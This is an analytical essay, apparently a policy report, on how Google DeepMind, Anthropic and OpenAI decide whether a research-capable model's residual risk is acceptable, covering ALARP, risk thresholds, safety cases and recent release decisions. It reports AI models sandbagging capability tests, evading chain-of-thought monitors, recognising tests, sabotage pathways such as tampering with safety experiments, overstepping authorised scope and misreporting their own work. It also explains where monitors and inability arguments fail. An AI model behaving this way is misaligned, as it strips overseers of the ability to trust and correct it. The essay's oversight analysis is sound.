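Google seems willing to give up more innovation to secure model weights as the possible harm grows, much as HSE expects companies to spend more as the risk rises. For models that reach its cyber CCL, Google considers higher security likely not worth the innovation it would hold back. At automation level 1, it recommends exceptional security even though this may hold back innovation substantially. It has not made a similar statement about deployment mitigations, which do most to limit misalignment.

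Weighing benefits against risks also depends on who gains and who could be harmed. Google would get much of the benefit from faster research at Google, while a flawed successor model could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a company's willingness to accept a risk does not make it ethically acceptable, and that justifying it requires considering who bears it and who can obtain protection or redress. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, which reflects a similar concern.

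Google has reasonable grounds for not copying HSE's rules. Inspectors settle most ALARP questions by checking whether a company follows good practice, which regulators and industry have agreed over many years. Nobody has comparable experience with models that automate research. Critics also consider ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and stifling innovation (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

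ALARP also works poorly for the most extreme harms, unless someone first gives the harm a finite value or sets a separate limit on its probability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that compares AI safety cases with those in established industries, observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity appear infinite. It suggests that ALARP eases this problem, because a company can stop reducing a risk once further measures would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm had infinite weight, no measure would be disproportionate and the company could never stop.

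These difficulties make HSE's figures hard to apply to AI, but Google could still ask HSE's questions in the same order. Without needing a formula, it could first state which risks it would refuse regardless of benefit, and then presume in favour of further safeguards for the rest.

### The dispute over numerical thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies instead mainly use capability thresholds, such as Google's CCLs, which do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

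A company that has spent months training a model has a strong incentive to conclude that its risk is acceptable. A numerical risk threshold is harder to bend if the company sets it beforehand. Numerical thresholds also measure different dangers in a common unit, which helps a company compare them and avoid spending heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger risk from automated research.

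A numerical limit also leaves companies free to choose their safeguards. If a regulator requires chain-of-thought monitoring, the rule may become useless once models' written reasoning stops revealing much. A limit on expected harm would still apply, and the company would have to find another safeguard.

Opponents reply that the estimates are too poor to support such limits. AI models have many uses, developers cannot list every path to harm, and automated research has caused no disasters from which to calculate a rate. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a threshold encourages companies to produce low estimates. Pressure that once affected the choice of limit could then affect the calculation instead.

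In the worked example, an assessor might know the number of uses precisely and the propensity roughly, but have very little evidence about how often a harmful act would lead to severe harm. If that chance could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the highest permissible miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 0.1%. Reporting the middle figure of 1% as fact would overstate how precisely the limit is known.

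Capability thresholds avoid some of this uncertainty because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. But companies still have to decide how much risk to accept once a model crosses a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that established standards usually base this decision on explicit methods for working out tolerable risk. Many AI organisations instead consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they use different baselines. A model that adds little risk compared with a rival's model might add a great deal compared with a world without AI.

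Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies would define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates could also inform decisions directly, but would not determine them unless the estimates became more reliable. The researchers consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to choose the limits.

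This is sensible, although it needs some adjustment for ML R&D. A model at a CCL has already crossed the capability threshold, so the company cannot use that threshold to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. For that, it needs either a risk threshold or a careful judgement about the remaining risk.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a company can set a risk tolerance without a reliable estimate of the risk. Choosing to accept no more than one severe event a century is a value judgement that requires no data about the model, though poor data make it hard to tell whether the company meets that limit. Google could therefore publish a tolerance now and treat its estimates as one part of the evidence.

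A published tolerance would also make disagreements easier to resolve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same result. Two assessors who apply Google's current wording may disagree because they expect different outcomes or because they tolerate different amounts of risk, and nobody can tell which. With a common tolerance, they would only have to compare their estimates.

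### Structured judgement and safety cases

Structured judgement means answering a fixed set of questions and giving reasons and evidence for each answer. HSE allows this even for new technology, and its guide to ALARP accepts qualitative comparisons where the answer is reasonably clear. For chemical sites, HSE reduced the main argument to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why has it not done so? The closer the risk was to the upper limit, the more detailed the analysis had to be.

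A safety case can organise these answers in at least three ways without relying on a single best estimate of the risk.

When the chance of severe harm is disputed, one way to justify a decision is to show that it holds across the whole plausible range. In the example, the permissible miss rate lies between 0.1% and 10%. Safeguards that miss less than 0.1% of harmful acts would be strong enough on any estimate, and safeguards that miss more than 10% would be too weak on any estimate. Between those values, the decision depends on the chance of severe harm, so the company should study that chance further, improve the safeguards or restrict the deployment.

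This approach works only if the range reflects the real uncertainty. HSE expects assessors to test how their assumptions affect the result, and it requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially where harm could be irreversible. It also warns against treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, though it accepts that a persistent lack may be informative if people have searched thoroughly. For an AI model, a thorough search would include attempts to find concealed behaviour as well as many ordinary tests.

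Another way is to show that a particular path to harm is closed. Suppose a company worries that a model will corrupt the tests that decide whether its successor is safe. The company could keep those tests on separate systems, give the model no credentials for them and have a different team run them. Its evidence would be that skilled attackers, helped by copies of the model, had tried and failed to reach the tests. If the barrier is sound, the argument holds however often the model would attempt sabotage.

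The argument covers only that path, and an overlooked password could invalidate it. A good safety case should therefore list the discoveries that would undermine each claim and the paths that remain open, since a model that cannot access the tests may still be able to give its researchers bad advice.

A company can also limit harm by promising to suspend the model after the first harmful act it catches. If the safeguards miss a share m of such acts, the expected number of misses before the first catch is m/(1 − m), which is about 0.01 at a miss rate of 1% and one at 50%. This number doesn't depend on the model's propensity to misbehave, because a model that misbehaves more often also gets caught sooner.

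Suspending models after every minor fault would make most of them unusable, so a company would have to reserve this rule for serious acts. The calculation also assumes the acts happen one at a time and each has the same chance of escaping detection. But thousands of copies running at once could do a great deal before staff reacted, and a careful model might act only when it was very unlikely to be caught. The promise to suspend a model also has to be credible, but OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test after the June security alert.

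These arguments still require judgement, and confident language can hide a weak estimate just as a precise number can. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper on using complex models in safety-critical industries, proposes that safety auditors evaluate a model's risk independently. It also proposes that companies document why the remaining risk is tolerable and why reducing it further would be disproportionate. For an AI research model, that record should include the safeguards the company rejected and what they would have cost.

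The record should also specify what would reopen the decision. Van Lier and colleagues argue that acceptability requires people to be able to revise an assessment as new risks appear. In the worked example, suppose the company improves its safeguards so that they miss only 0.1% of open harmful acts but still half of concealed ones. The company can then stay within its 1% limit only while the model conceals less than about 1.8% of its harmful acts. It could write that figure into the safety case and commit to suspending the deployment if an audit finds a higher share.

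## How Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have decided actual cases

Google DeepMind has not publicly reported that any of its models reached an ML R&D CCL, so there is no public example of it applying its CCL rule to a research-capable model. The nearest case is Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September 2026. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, so the case shows how the company handles this lower threshold. Google's decision was easier a year earlier because it could still argue that its models were unable to do serious harm on their own.

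### Gemini 3 Pro and the argument from inability

In November 2025, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The model did better than the Gemini 2.5 models, especially at an experiment on how performance changes with scale and at speeding up a training program. Its combined score was still substantially below the alert threshold for the two ML R&D CCLs. Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL in any other area either, so Google judged it acceptable for deployment without relying on how the model tended to behave.

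Google also had a separate argument about scheming, which means secretly pursuing an aim that the developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had set it out in a 2025 paper. It has four steps:

1. To do severe harm by scheming, a model needs basic situational awareness and the stealth of the best humans.
2. A model with those abilities should be able to pass certain tests of them.
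3. The model fails the tests, even though the testers have tried to bring out its best performance.
4. The model therefore cannot do severe harm by scheming, whatever it is inclined to do.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to measure the model's propensities. If a model can't cause a particular harm, its developer doesn't need to know how often it would try to.

The third step is the weakest. Suppose assessors think, before testing, that there is a 20% chance a model has the dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model with it fails 10% of the time, either because the testers used it badly or because it held back. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is still 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. If a capable model would fail half the time, that chance rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%.

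A model with little situational awareness will find it hard to deliberately underperform at the right moment, because it first has to notice that it is being tested. This supports the argument as long as awareness really is low, but a highly aware model could choose to score badly on the awareness tests too. As models get better at recognising tests, a low score becomes weaker evidence of inability, and this can happen before scores start to rise.

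Gemini 3 Pro's low scores on situational awareness and stealth fit the inability argument reasonably well. However, the stealth result seems incomplete, because Google describes five stealth tests but gives a score out of four.

### What Google found about Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the ML R&D CCLs and the stealth TCL together under loss of control. It also includes assessments that Google had not published for earlier models. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, these cover how far models have automated research within Google DeepMind, what loss-of-control risk the models might pose, and how well aligned their propensities are.

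In a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, Google says it could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching three thresholds: the CCL for cyber attacks, the CCL for biological weapons information, and the stealth TCL. The summary does not list either ML R&D CCL.

Google defines the TCL by what it cannot rule out, and it could not rule out that Argon was *approaching* that level. This does not mean Google found that Argon had reached the TCL or had tried to undermine anyone's control. Such an assessment can also be temporary. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 model, had reached the CCL for chemical and biological weapons, but later concluded from further analysis that it had not.

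On machine learning research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which bears on acceleration level 1. It also found that models were automating some components of the work while humans remained involved, and this continued involvement bears on automation level 1.

It may seem odd that models can automate parts of research without speeding up the whole, but simple arithmetic explains it. If AI helps with a share f of the work and does that share s times faster, the overall speed-up is:

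1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half of the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if AI did its half instantly, research would only go twice as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the other half. A laboratory could therefore use AI for many tasks and still produce new models at nearly the usual pace.

The same formula shows why such a finding may not last. If AI did nine tenths of the work ten times faster, the speed-up would be 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. Google once gave a doubling as an example of the threshold. A laboratory at 1.8 is just below that and one at 5.3 is far above it, although the AI is no faster at any single task, because people hand over a larger share of the work. An assessor should therefore ask Google for that share and its trend, as well as the overall result.

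Google also published its findings within weeks of announcing Argon, so its researchers had had little time to build their work around the finished model. The finding of no acceleration is therefore partly about earlier models. It is reasonable evidence that Google had not crossed the acceleration threshold by October 2026, but weaker evidence of how Argon would affect the pace of research over the following year.

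### How the argument changes when a model may be able

Once Google could no longer confidently rule out the relevant abilities, it could not argue that the model was unable to do harm. The two remaining arguments are that the model would be stopped if it tried and that it is very unlikely to try.

| Argument | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Failed tests of capability, with a real effort to bring out the model's best | The testers used the model badly, or it held back |
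| Safeguards would stop it | Tests of the safeguards by people and models trying to defeat them | The monitors miss concealed acts, or staff react too late |
| It is very unlikely to try | Alignment tests, logs of real use and training records | The model behaves better in tests, or the behaviour is rare and the tests are few |

A case based on inability needs only that row, but a case without it usually needs both of the others because neither is strong enough alone. If safeguards stop 99% of harmful acts, the number that get through still depends on how many the model attempts, and a model that rarely attempts any still needs safeguards for the exceptions.

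Google collected both kinds of evidence for Argon. It built a platform for monitoring agents, with some monitors that read the model's chain of thought and others that look at its actions. A dedicated team responds to alerts. According to Mowshowitz, Google treats this system as a second line of defence behind alignment. For the alignment assessment, Google looked at cheating, overreach and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose).

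In its summary, Google gives more weight to mitigations than to propensities, the other ground for accepting a model at the TCL. It says it added the mitigations in response to Argon's greater capabilities. This is the safer choice because relying on propensities alone would have required Google to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to real use, and Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models do. He finds mixed evidence on how much this affects the results.

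Google gives the key assumptions of its loss-of-control assessment a part of their own. From the safeguards it relies on, an assessor can work out three that any such argument needs:

- Monitors can follow the model's reasoning when it does something difficult.
- The model's behaviour in tests is a fair guide to its behaviour at work.
- Monitoring covers the places where the model could do serious damage, and staff act on alerts in time.

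The evidence on the monitors is mixed. According to Mowshowitz, Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, and Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques. Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a reason to, but it then does worse on hard tasks.

The argument from inability has therefore become narrower. In 2025, Google could argue that its models lacked the stealth to do severe harm at all. With Argon, it can argue only that the model cannot hide its reasoning while doing something very difficult. This is more reassuring about a long, elaborate plan to corrupt a research programme than about damage that takes little thought, such as a small change to a file that many experiments depend on. For simple acts like that, Google needs safeguards that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning, such as limits on access and a second person's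 approval.

To keep this evidence useful, Google sensibly avoids training its models directly against the monitors or using the monitors' output as a training signal. Either could teach a model to conceal bad behaviour.

A passage Mowshowitz quotes shows why good behaviour can be hard to interpret. Argon considers tampering with a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run, but writes that it shouldn't because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A grader would rightly record no misbehaviour in that run, but a worry about being found out gives a model less reason to behave well when it thinks nobody is looking. A single passage can't establish how common this reasoning is, and a model's written reasons may not drive its choices. It would still be useful to measure whether the rate of tampering rises when the model has good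 reason to believe that nobody will ever examine the work.

Mowshowitz also found many of Google's scores hard to interpret, and he objects that Google compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead. The choice of comparison is a distraction when judging residual risk, because a model can be better than every predecessor and still misbehave too often for the work its developer wants to give it.

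### How Anthropic turns evidence into a rating

Somewhat earlier, Anthropic had to argue that a model's risk was acceptable without relying fully on the model's inability to cause harm. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) examined the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The company chose the term "sabotage" because it is broader than "loss of control". Anthropic expects a loss of control to come about through sabotage, but sabotage could also lead to other catastrophes.

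In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman explains that his team began its argument with nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. For each pathway, the team identified a critical action, the key first thing the model would have to do, such as tampering with the results of safety experiments, stealing its own weights or sabotaging government decisions. The team then tried to rule out each pathway in some detail. Bowman considers starting with the pathways important because it made the argument possible to navigate.

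Focusing on the critical action is more practical because testers can observe whether a model tampers with an experiment when it gets the chance. The final catastrophe is almost impossible to test because it may be years away and depend on many other people's choices.

For each pathway, an assessor has to judge whether the model is inclined to take the critical action (propensity), whether its work gives it the chance (opportunity), and whether anyone or anything would stop it (safeguards). For tampering with safety experiments, suppose that audits have rarely found a model falsifying data, that the model writes the code for the experiments but has no access to the final analysis, and that staff repeat any result that matters. Each fact is modest evidence alone, but together they make a decent case that this pathway is closed. They also show which change would reopen it, such as giving the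 model control of the final analysis.

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, though not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that risk level but disputed parts of the reasoning. The pilot tried the method on a model whose capabilities were still limited, and the conclusion rested partly on those limits. The report is now mainly useful as a template for later ones.

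Anthropic wrote the pilot so that the analysis could cover later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles. It therefore left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's deployment and ended with a list of conditions that a new model would have to meet. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, so the verdict applied to it too. Stating such conditions in advance is good practice because it commits the company to a new assessment when a model falls outside them. The drawback is that the analysis includes little evidence of how the model behaved in real work, even though the verdict is about that setting.

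The list of pathways can also make the evidence look more varied than it is. Nine pathways sound like nine separate chances for the model to be safe, but the same model walks down all of them. Let q be the chance that the model has a harmful disposition strong enough to act on, and s the average chance that it succeeds on a given pathway if it has one. With nine pathways, the total risk is at most:

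q × 9 × s

In an invented example, q is 5% and s is 0.2%, so the total is at most 0.09%. If an audit uncovers a troubling tendency and the assessors raise q to 20%, this upper limit rises fourfold to 0.36%, although nothing about any single pathway has changed. If the company instead gives the model more access, which raises s to 1% and leaves q at 5%, the limit rises to 0.45%. Bad news about propensity and a large increase in opportunity can therefore affect the verdict similarly.

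Anthropic most recently changed its risk rating from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Between the two ratings, Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins and the gaps in its audits and monitors, and Opus 5 still misbehaved in some of the replications. An assessor who had given full credit to the earlier audits and monitors would have had good reason to raise the risk rating even if the model had not changed.

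Besides the incidents, the increase may also have come from Opus 5.5 being a newer and more capable model, since a more capable model can raise s just by being better at avoiding detection. A one-word rating cannot distinguish these causes, which call for different responses. The company should look at training if the increase came from propensity, at what the model can access if it came from opportunity, and at the monitors if it came from the safeguards.

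The size of the step is also unclear. "Low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times the risk, so two readers may imagine quite different risks. Anthropic would make the rating much more useful by publishing, for each pathway, which of the three judgements had changed since the last report and roughly by how much. It could do this without claiming to estimate the total risk precisely.

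A model may suspect that it is being tested, which weakens the evidence on propensity, and adding more pathways will not fix this. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested in spring 2026, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that this awareness rose sharply in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those involving resistance to shutdown or high autonomy.

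The institute concludes that developers can no longer rely mainly on testing before deployment to keep models under control. It wants them to make more use of releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents well and repeatedly renewing their authorisation. Repeated renewal suits ML R&D particularly well. A company could grant a model access to its research systems for three months, say, and let the access lapse unless someone reviews the logs and approves it again. The people who want to continue would then have to justify doing so. Testing before use would still be necessary, because a research model could do lasting damage in its first weeks.

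### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further than Google or Anthropic by withholding a finished model. In late September 2026, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because of the way the model communicated with users about the work it had done and because it did not do well enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes both reasons from the company.

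The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned a public release for October and dropped it after internal safety tests. Bloomberg adds that the company scrapped the update to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI's quoted explanation contains no rate of misbehaviour, no limit that the model exceeded and no description of the harm the company feared.

Even so, OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 largely because of its propensities: it did not keep reliably enough to the limits that people had set for it. A dangerous capability was not enough by itself to prevent a release, since OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability reached the company's Critical level.

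A model may produce poor results of this kind because it understands that it lacks permission and goes ahead anyway, or because it misjudges what it has permission to do. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra had done something close to the latter when it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. Both count as leaving the authorised scope and can do the same damage. However, clearer instructions and explicit permission checks should help a model that misjudges its authority but would do little about one that knowingly exceeds it.

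The complaint about communication is at least as important for research. A researcher can throw out an experiment's result if the agent reports that it changed the data, but may build further work on a false result if the agent leaves the change out. Asking an agent what it did is one of the easiest safeguards to use, and it fails when the agent oversteps and then describes its work badly.

OpenAI does not mention severity in its explanation, but it had recent experience of the "severity of related events". The Hugging Face attack in July had shown what can happen when models ignore their limits.

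There are two reasons not to read too much into the refusal. It came during the pause that followed the network escape of 20 September, when the company was already under pressure and may have found it easier to postpone a release. The company also had a commercial reason to refuse, as well as a safety one, because customers notice when an agent oversteps. A business that asks an agent to tidy one folder will be angry if it reorganises the whole drive.

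The two would not always lead to the same decision. A model that did excellent work for customers and very occasionally weakened a safety test for its successor would produce no complaints. The GPT-6.1 decision shows that OpenAI will give up a release over frequent, visible overreach. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if it suspected rare, hidden sabotage in a model that customers loved.

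The decision left OpenAI without its planned update for about seven weeks, during what Bloomberg describes as a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers. A large company can withstand a delay of that length, but it is long enough that the decision was more than symbolic.

### The releases that followed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. By then the company had cut off its most capable systems' internet access and resumed training them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", which is closely related to the complaint that GPT-6.1 did not describe its work properly. Bloomberg reports OpenAI's claim that the new model follows users' directions more closely when it produces documents and spreadsheets. That is welcome, but it doesn't show whether the model stays within its authority on a company's servers. The best evidence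 that OpenAI had corrected the fault would be how often GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 exceeded their authority on the same tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally at the High level for AI self-improvement, according to the system card as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's framework describes that level as an effect equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The word "externally" leaves open whether OpenAI had already used a model at this level inside the company.

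OpenAI has now released a model above its lower threshold for research ability, while Google has reported no model above either of its ML R&D CCLs. OpenAI's model is not necessarily better at research, because OpenAI's threshold concerns how much a model helps each researcher, while Google's acceleration threshold concerns the overall pace of progress. If a model greatly sped up half of every researcher's work, the laboratory's overall pace would still less than double, because the other half would take as long as before. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold and remain below Google's acceleration CCL.

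Google's written requirements at a CCL are stronger than OpenAI's at the High level, but they start at a threshold that is harder to reach. OpenAI has also been stricter in practice than its written rule for the High level, since it withheld GPT-6.1 over behaviour that the required security controls do not address.

Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and security, in October 2026. By Google's own measurements, alerts about serious misaligned behaviour in coding work with its teams fell by almost 80% compared with Argon, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Google also found that Carbon attempted to cheat in 0.4% of cases on a standard set of programming tasks and never succeeded.

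The 0.4% figure is a better measure of propensity than the success rate of zero, because it counts how often the model tries to cheat. The success rate also depends on how hard the test is to cheat, so the same model might succeed more often in an environment with weaker defences.

The fall in alerts is promising because it comes from real work, but alerts would also fall if Carbon had become better at concealment. Google's policy of not training against its monitors makes that less likely. Even so, someone should check a sample of the work that raised no alert before Google relaxes any safeguard.

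Actions beyond the scope of a task, the fault that kept GPT-6.1 off the market, fell by only 26% from Argon to Carbon, so Carbon would still overstep in about 74 cases for every 100 in which Argon did. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often Argon overstepped and what the actions were, which the percentage doesn't show. Google also reports a 29% fall in what it calls "under-service". A developer can easily reduce overstepping by making a model more cautious, but that would presumably also make it leave more of its work undone, so a fall in both suggests that Carbon's judgement improved.

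Google first gave Carbon to a limited group of cyber defenders and planned to extend access to more partners before a wider release. Carbon's hacking ability is enough to explain that caution, so the staged release is not clear evidence that Google gave any weight to propensity. A November copy of Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, whose latest entry is dated 5 November, lists a card for Argon but not for Carbon.

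Two weeks later, Google made another model, Gemini 4 Neon, available to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports Google's lowest rate of fabrication yet in internal testing of its coding platform. It also describes Neon as able to direct several other agents in parallel. Fabrication matters for research because an invented result can mislead a whole team. But the fabrication rate doesn't measure whether a model that hands out work to other agents correctly passes on the limits of its own authority. An agent that follows its own instructions could still cause trouble by giving other agents broader ones.

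### Comparing the three decisions

The main decisions differ most in how much propensity counted and in what an unwelcome result led to.

| | Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Capability thresholds, pace of research, monitoring, alignment tests | Pathways to sabotage, judged by propensity, opportunity and safeguards | Tests of staying within scope and of how the model reports its work |
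| Weight of propensity | Supports a case that rests mainly on safeguards | One of three judgements for each pathway | Main stated reason |
| Unwelcome result | Stealth TCL not ruled out | Risk rating rose from "very low" to "low" | Model did not reliably stay within scope |
| What followed | More safeguards, then release | Release with the higher rating | No release, and a successor about seven weeks later |

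The three companies were reacting to different kinds of result, so their decisions are not enough to conclude that OpenAI was the strictest. Google learned that its model might be able to evade oversight, and more safeguards are a sensible response to a possible ability. OpenAI saw its model actually doing something it should not. A developer that found the same behaviour in Argon might have withheld it too. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra after AISI had found it carrying out simulated attacks beyond its task.

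The publicly known decisions are also a biased sample, because a company that drops a version in development for behaving badly may never mention it. If Google or Anthropic routinely did this, their published cases would contain only models that had passed, and the companies would look more lenient than they are. OpenAI's refusal became public after the press learned of a planned release.

None of the three companies points to a limit that it had published before the results came in. Google did not state how much stealth would be too much, Anthropic had not said which rating would prevent a release, and OpenAI gave no maximum rate of overstepping that GPT-6.1 exceeded. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the companies followed a rule or made a reasonable choice at the time. Mowshowitz thinks their practical decisions have so far seemed reasonable, but complains that "no one is willing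 to commit to anything". He also warns that broad overall assessments work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wants to look safe.

Scope would be a good subject for developers' first commitments, because staying within authorised limits is easier to define than being aligned. All three companies have had recent incidents that show what can happen when a model exceeds those limits. A developer could choose a fixed set of research tasks, decide before testing how many serious oversteps it will tolerate, and keep the same limit for the next model. OpenAI could have set such a limit for GPT-6.2 in the seven weeks after it turned down GPT-6.1, when it knew exactly which fault it was trying to correct.

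## Who decides, and how an outsider can check the decision

A limit on how often a model may overstep only works if someone has the authority to block the model's deployment. At Google, that authority lies with what Google DeepMind calls the "appropriate governance function", which must find the residual risk acceptable before any external or high-risk internal deployment. Google doesn't name this body or say who sits on it.

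The governance section of Google's framework is a single paragraph. It describes Google's internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI reviewer calls the section thin because Google does not say who makes each decision, how a concern moves up the company, whether anyone has a veto or how disputes between teams are resolved.

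These details can change the outcome. Suppose the safety researchers think a model hides too many of its mistakes to run experiments unsupervised, and the team that wants to use it disagrees. If the dispute goes to an executive who has promised a launch date, the researchers will probably need overwhelming evidence to win. If a safety officer has a veto, the other team has to make the case for using the model. Outsiders can't tell from Google's text which arrangement is closer to Google's.

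Google normally tests a new model against its capability thresholds before the first external deployment, but the same unnamed body can approve an exception for a low-risk deployment, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. The body must first find that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. That condition is demanding if Google applies it strictly, but Google does not commit to reporting when it uses the exception.

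If a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities where this will help safety. This probably excludes a model whose risk Google believes it has mitigated, although that belief is what an outsider would most want to check.

### What can reopen a decision

Google may update a residual risk assessment, a safety case or the safeguards in response to what it learns after deployment, including from incidents. Any material update to a safety case goes back to the governance function for review. Google does not commit to suspend deployment during that review.

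The evidence need not involve any harm. Suppose Google let a model run experiments partly because a monitor had caught nearly every act of sabotage in tests. Before any harm occurs, engineers discover that the monitor misses sabotage if the model describes it as routine maintenance. Part of the argument for accepting the risk has failed, so someone should reconsider the decision.

A new version of the model can also require a new decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Google repeats its full capability assessment if the new version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. But a new version can be more prone to misbehave without being more capable, and this test would not detect that. If the model is at the stealth TCL, Google's periodic assessments of misalignment risk could reveal the change. For other models,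 Google would have to notice it through monitoring or by reviewing the residual risk of each new version.

Google also reviews the whole framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework or its own adherence to it has materially failed. The review covers whether Google has followed the framework, which is the hardest question for outsiders to answer, but Google doesn't commit to publishing the result.

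### Proportionality without a stated limit

Flynn and colleagues write that Google designed its framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity". Few people would object to that principle. The main criticism is that a company that has never stated how much risk is too much can use the principle to defend almost any decision.

A company might estimate that its research model will cause 0.002 severe events a year, and approve it. It estimates 0.006 for the next model and 0.02 for the one after that, and approves both because each is more useful than the last. The company can call its safeguards proportionate every time, yet the risk it accepts has risen tenfold without anyone deciding to raise it. If it had published a limit of 0.01, it would have had to improve the third model's safeguards, hold the model back or raise the limit in public.

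In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues similarly argue that a company with no explicit risk tolerance still has an implicit one, which follows from the safeguards it chooses, but that outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when it weakens. The researchers, from the risk management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

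The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, reached a compatible conclusion about version 3.0 of Google's framework, finding that Google describes its misuse thresholds in words instead of numbers and attributes its choice of CCLs to "ongoing analysis" without giving the details. Version 3.1 explains the process more clearly but still sets no limit on the remaining risk.

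Google's best defence is that the science is too immature for fixed limits, and that a bad limit may be worse than none. xAI's 2025 policy shows the danger of a bad limit. It set a maximum dishonesty rate of less than 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied this number to any particular threat or safeguard. Anyone can check whether a model meets the limit, but meeting it gives little reason to think the model is safe.

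Google also acknowledges that its assessments rely on judgement and will often be partly subjective. Stelling and colleagues concede that such discretion may be pragmatic while the technical questions are unsettled. They also scored companies' written commitments, so a company with strong internal controls that it had never described would get a low score.

This defence is reasonable for numerical limits, but it doesn't explain why Google cannot name its decision-maker, since saying who can stop a deployment requires no advance in AI science. The SaferAI scores support this distinction. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which suggests that companies already know much more about governing these decisions than about measuring the risk. But the median governance score was only 20%. Only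 Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

A company could also set a provisional limit before it sees the results and explain any later change, but it may have a legal reason to stay vague. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A precise commitment is easier to violate than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might advise against it. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring certain commitments from every company.

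### What the EU code requires

The European Union has partly done this. Its AI Act places special duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties, and Google has signed it.

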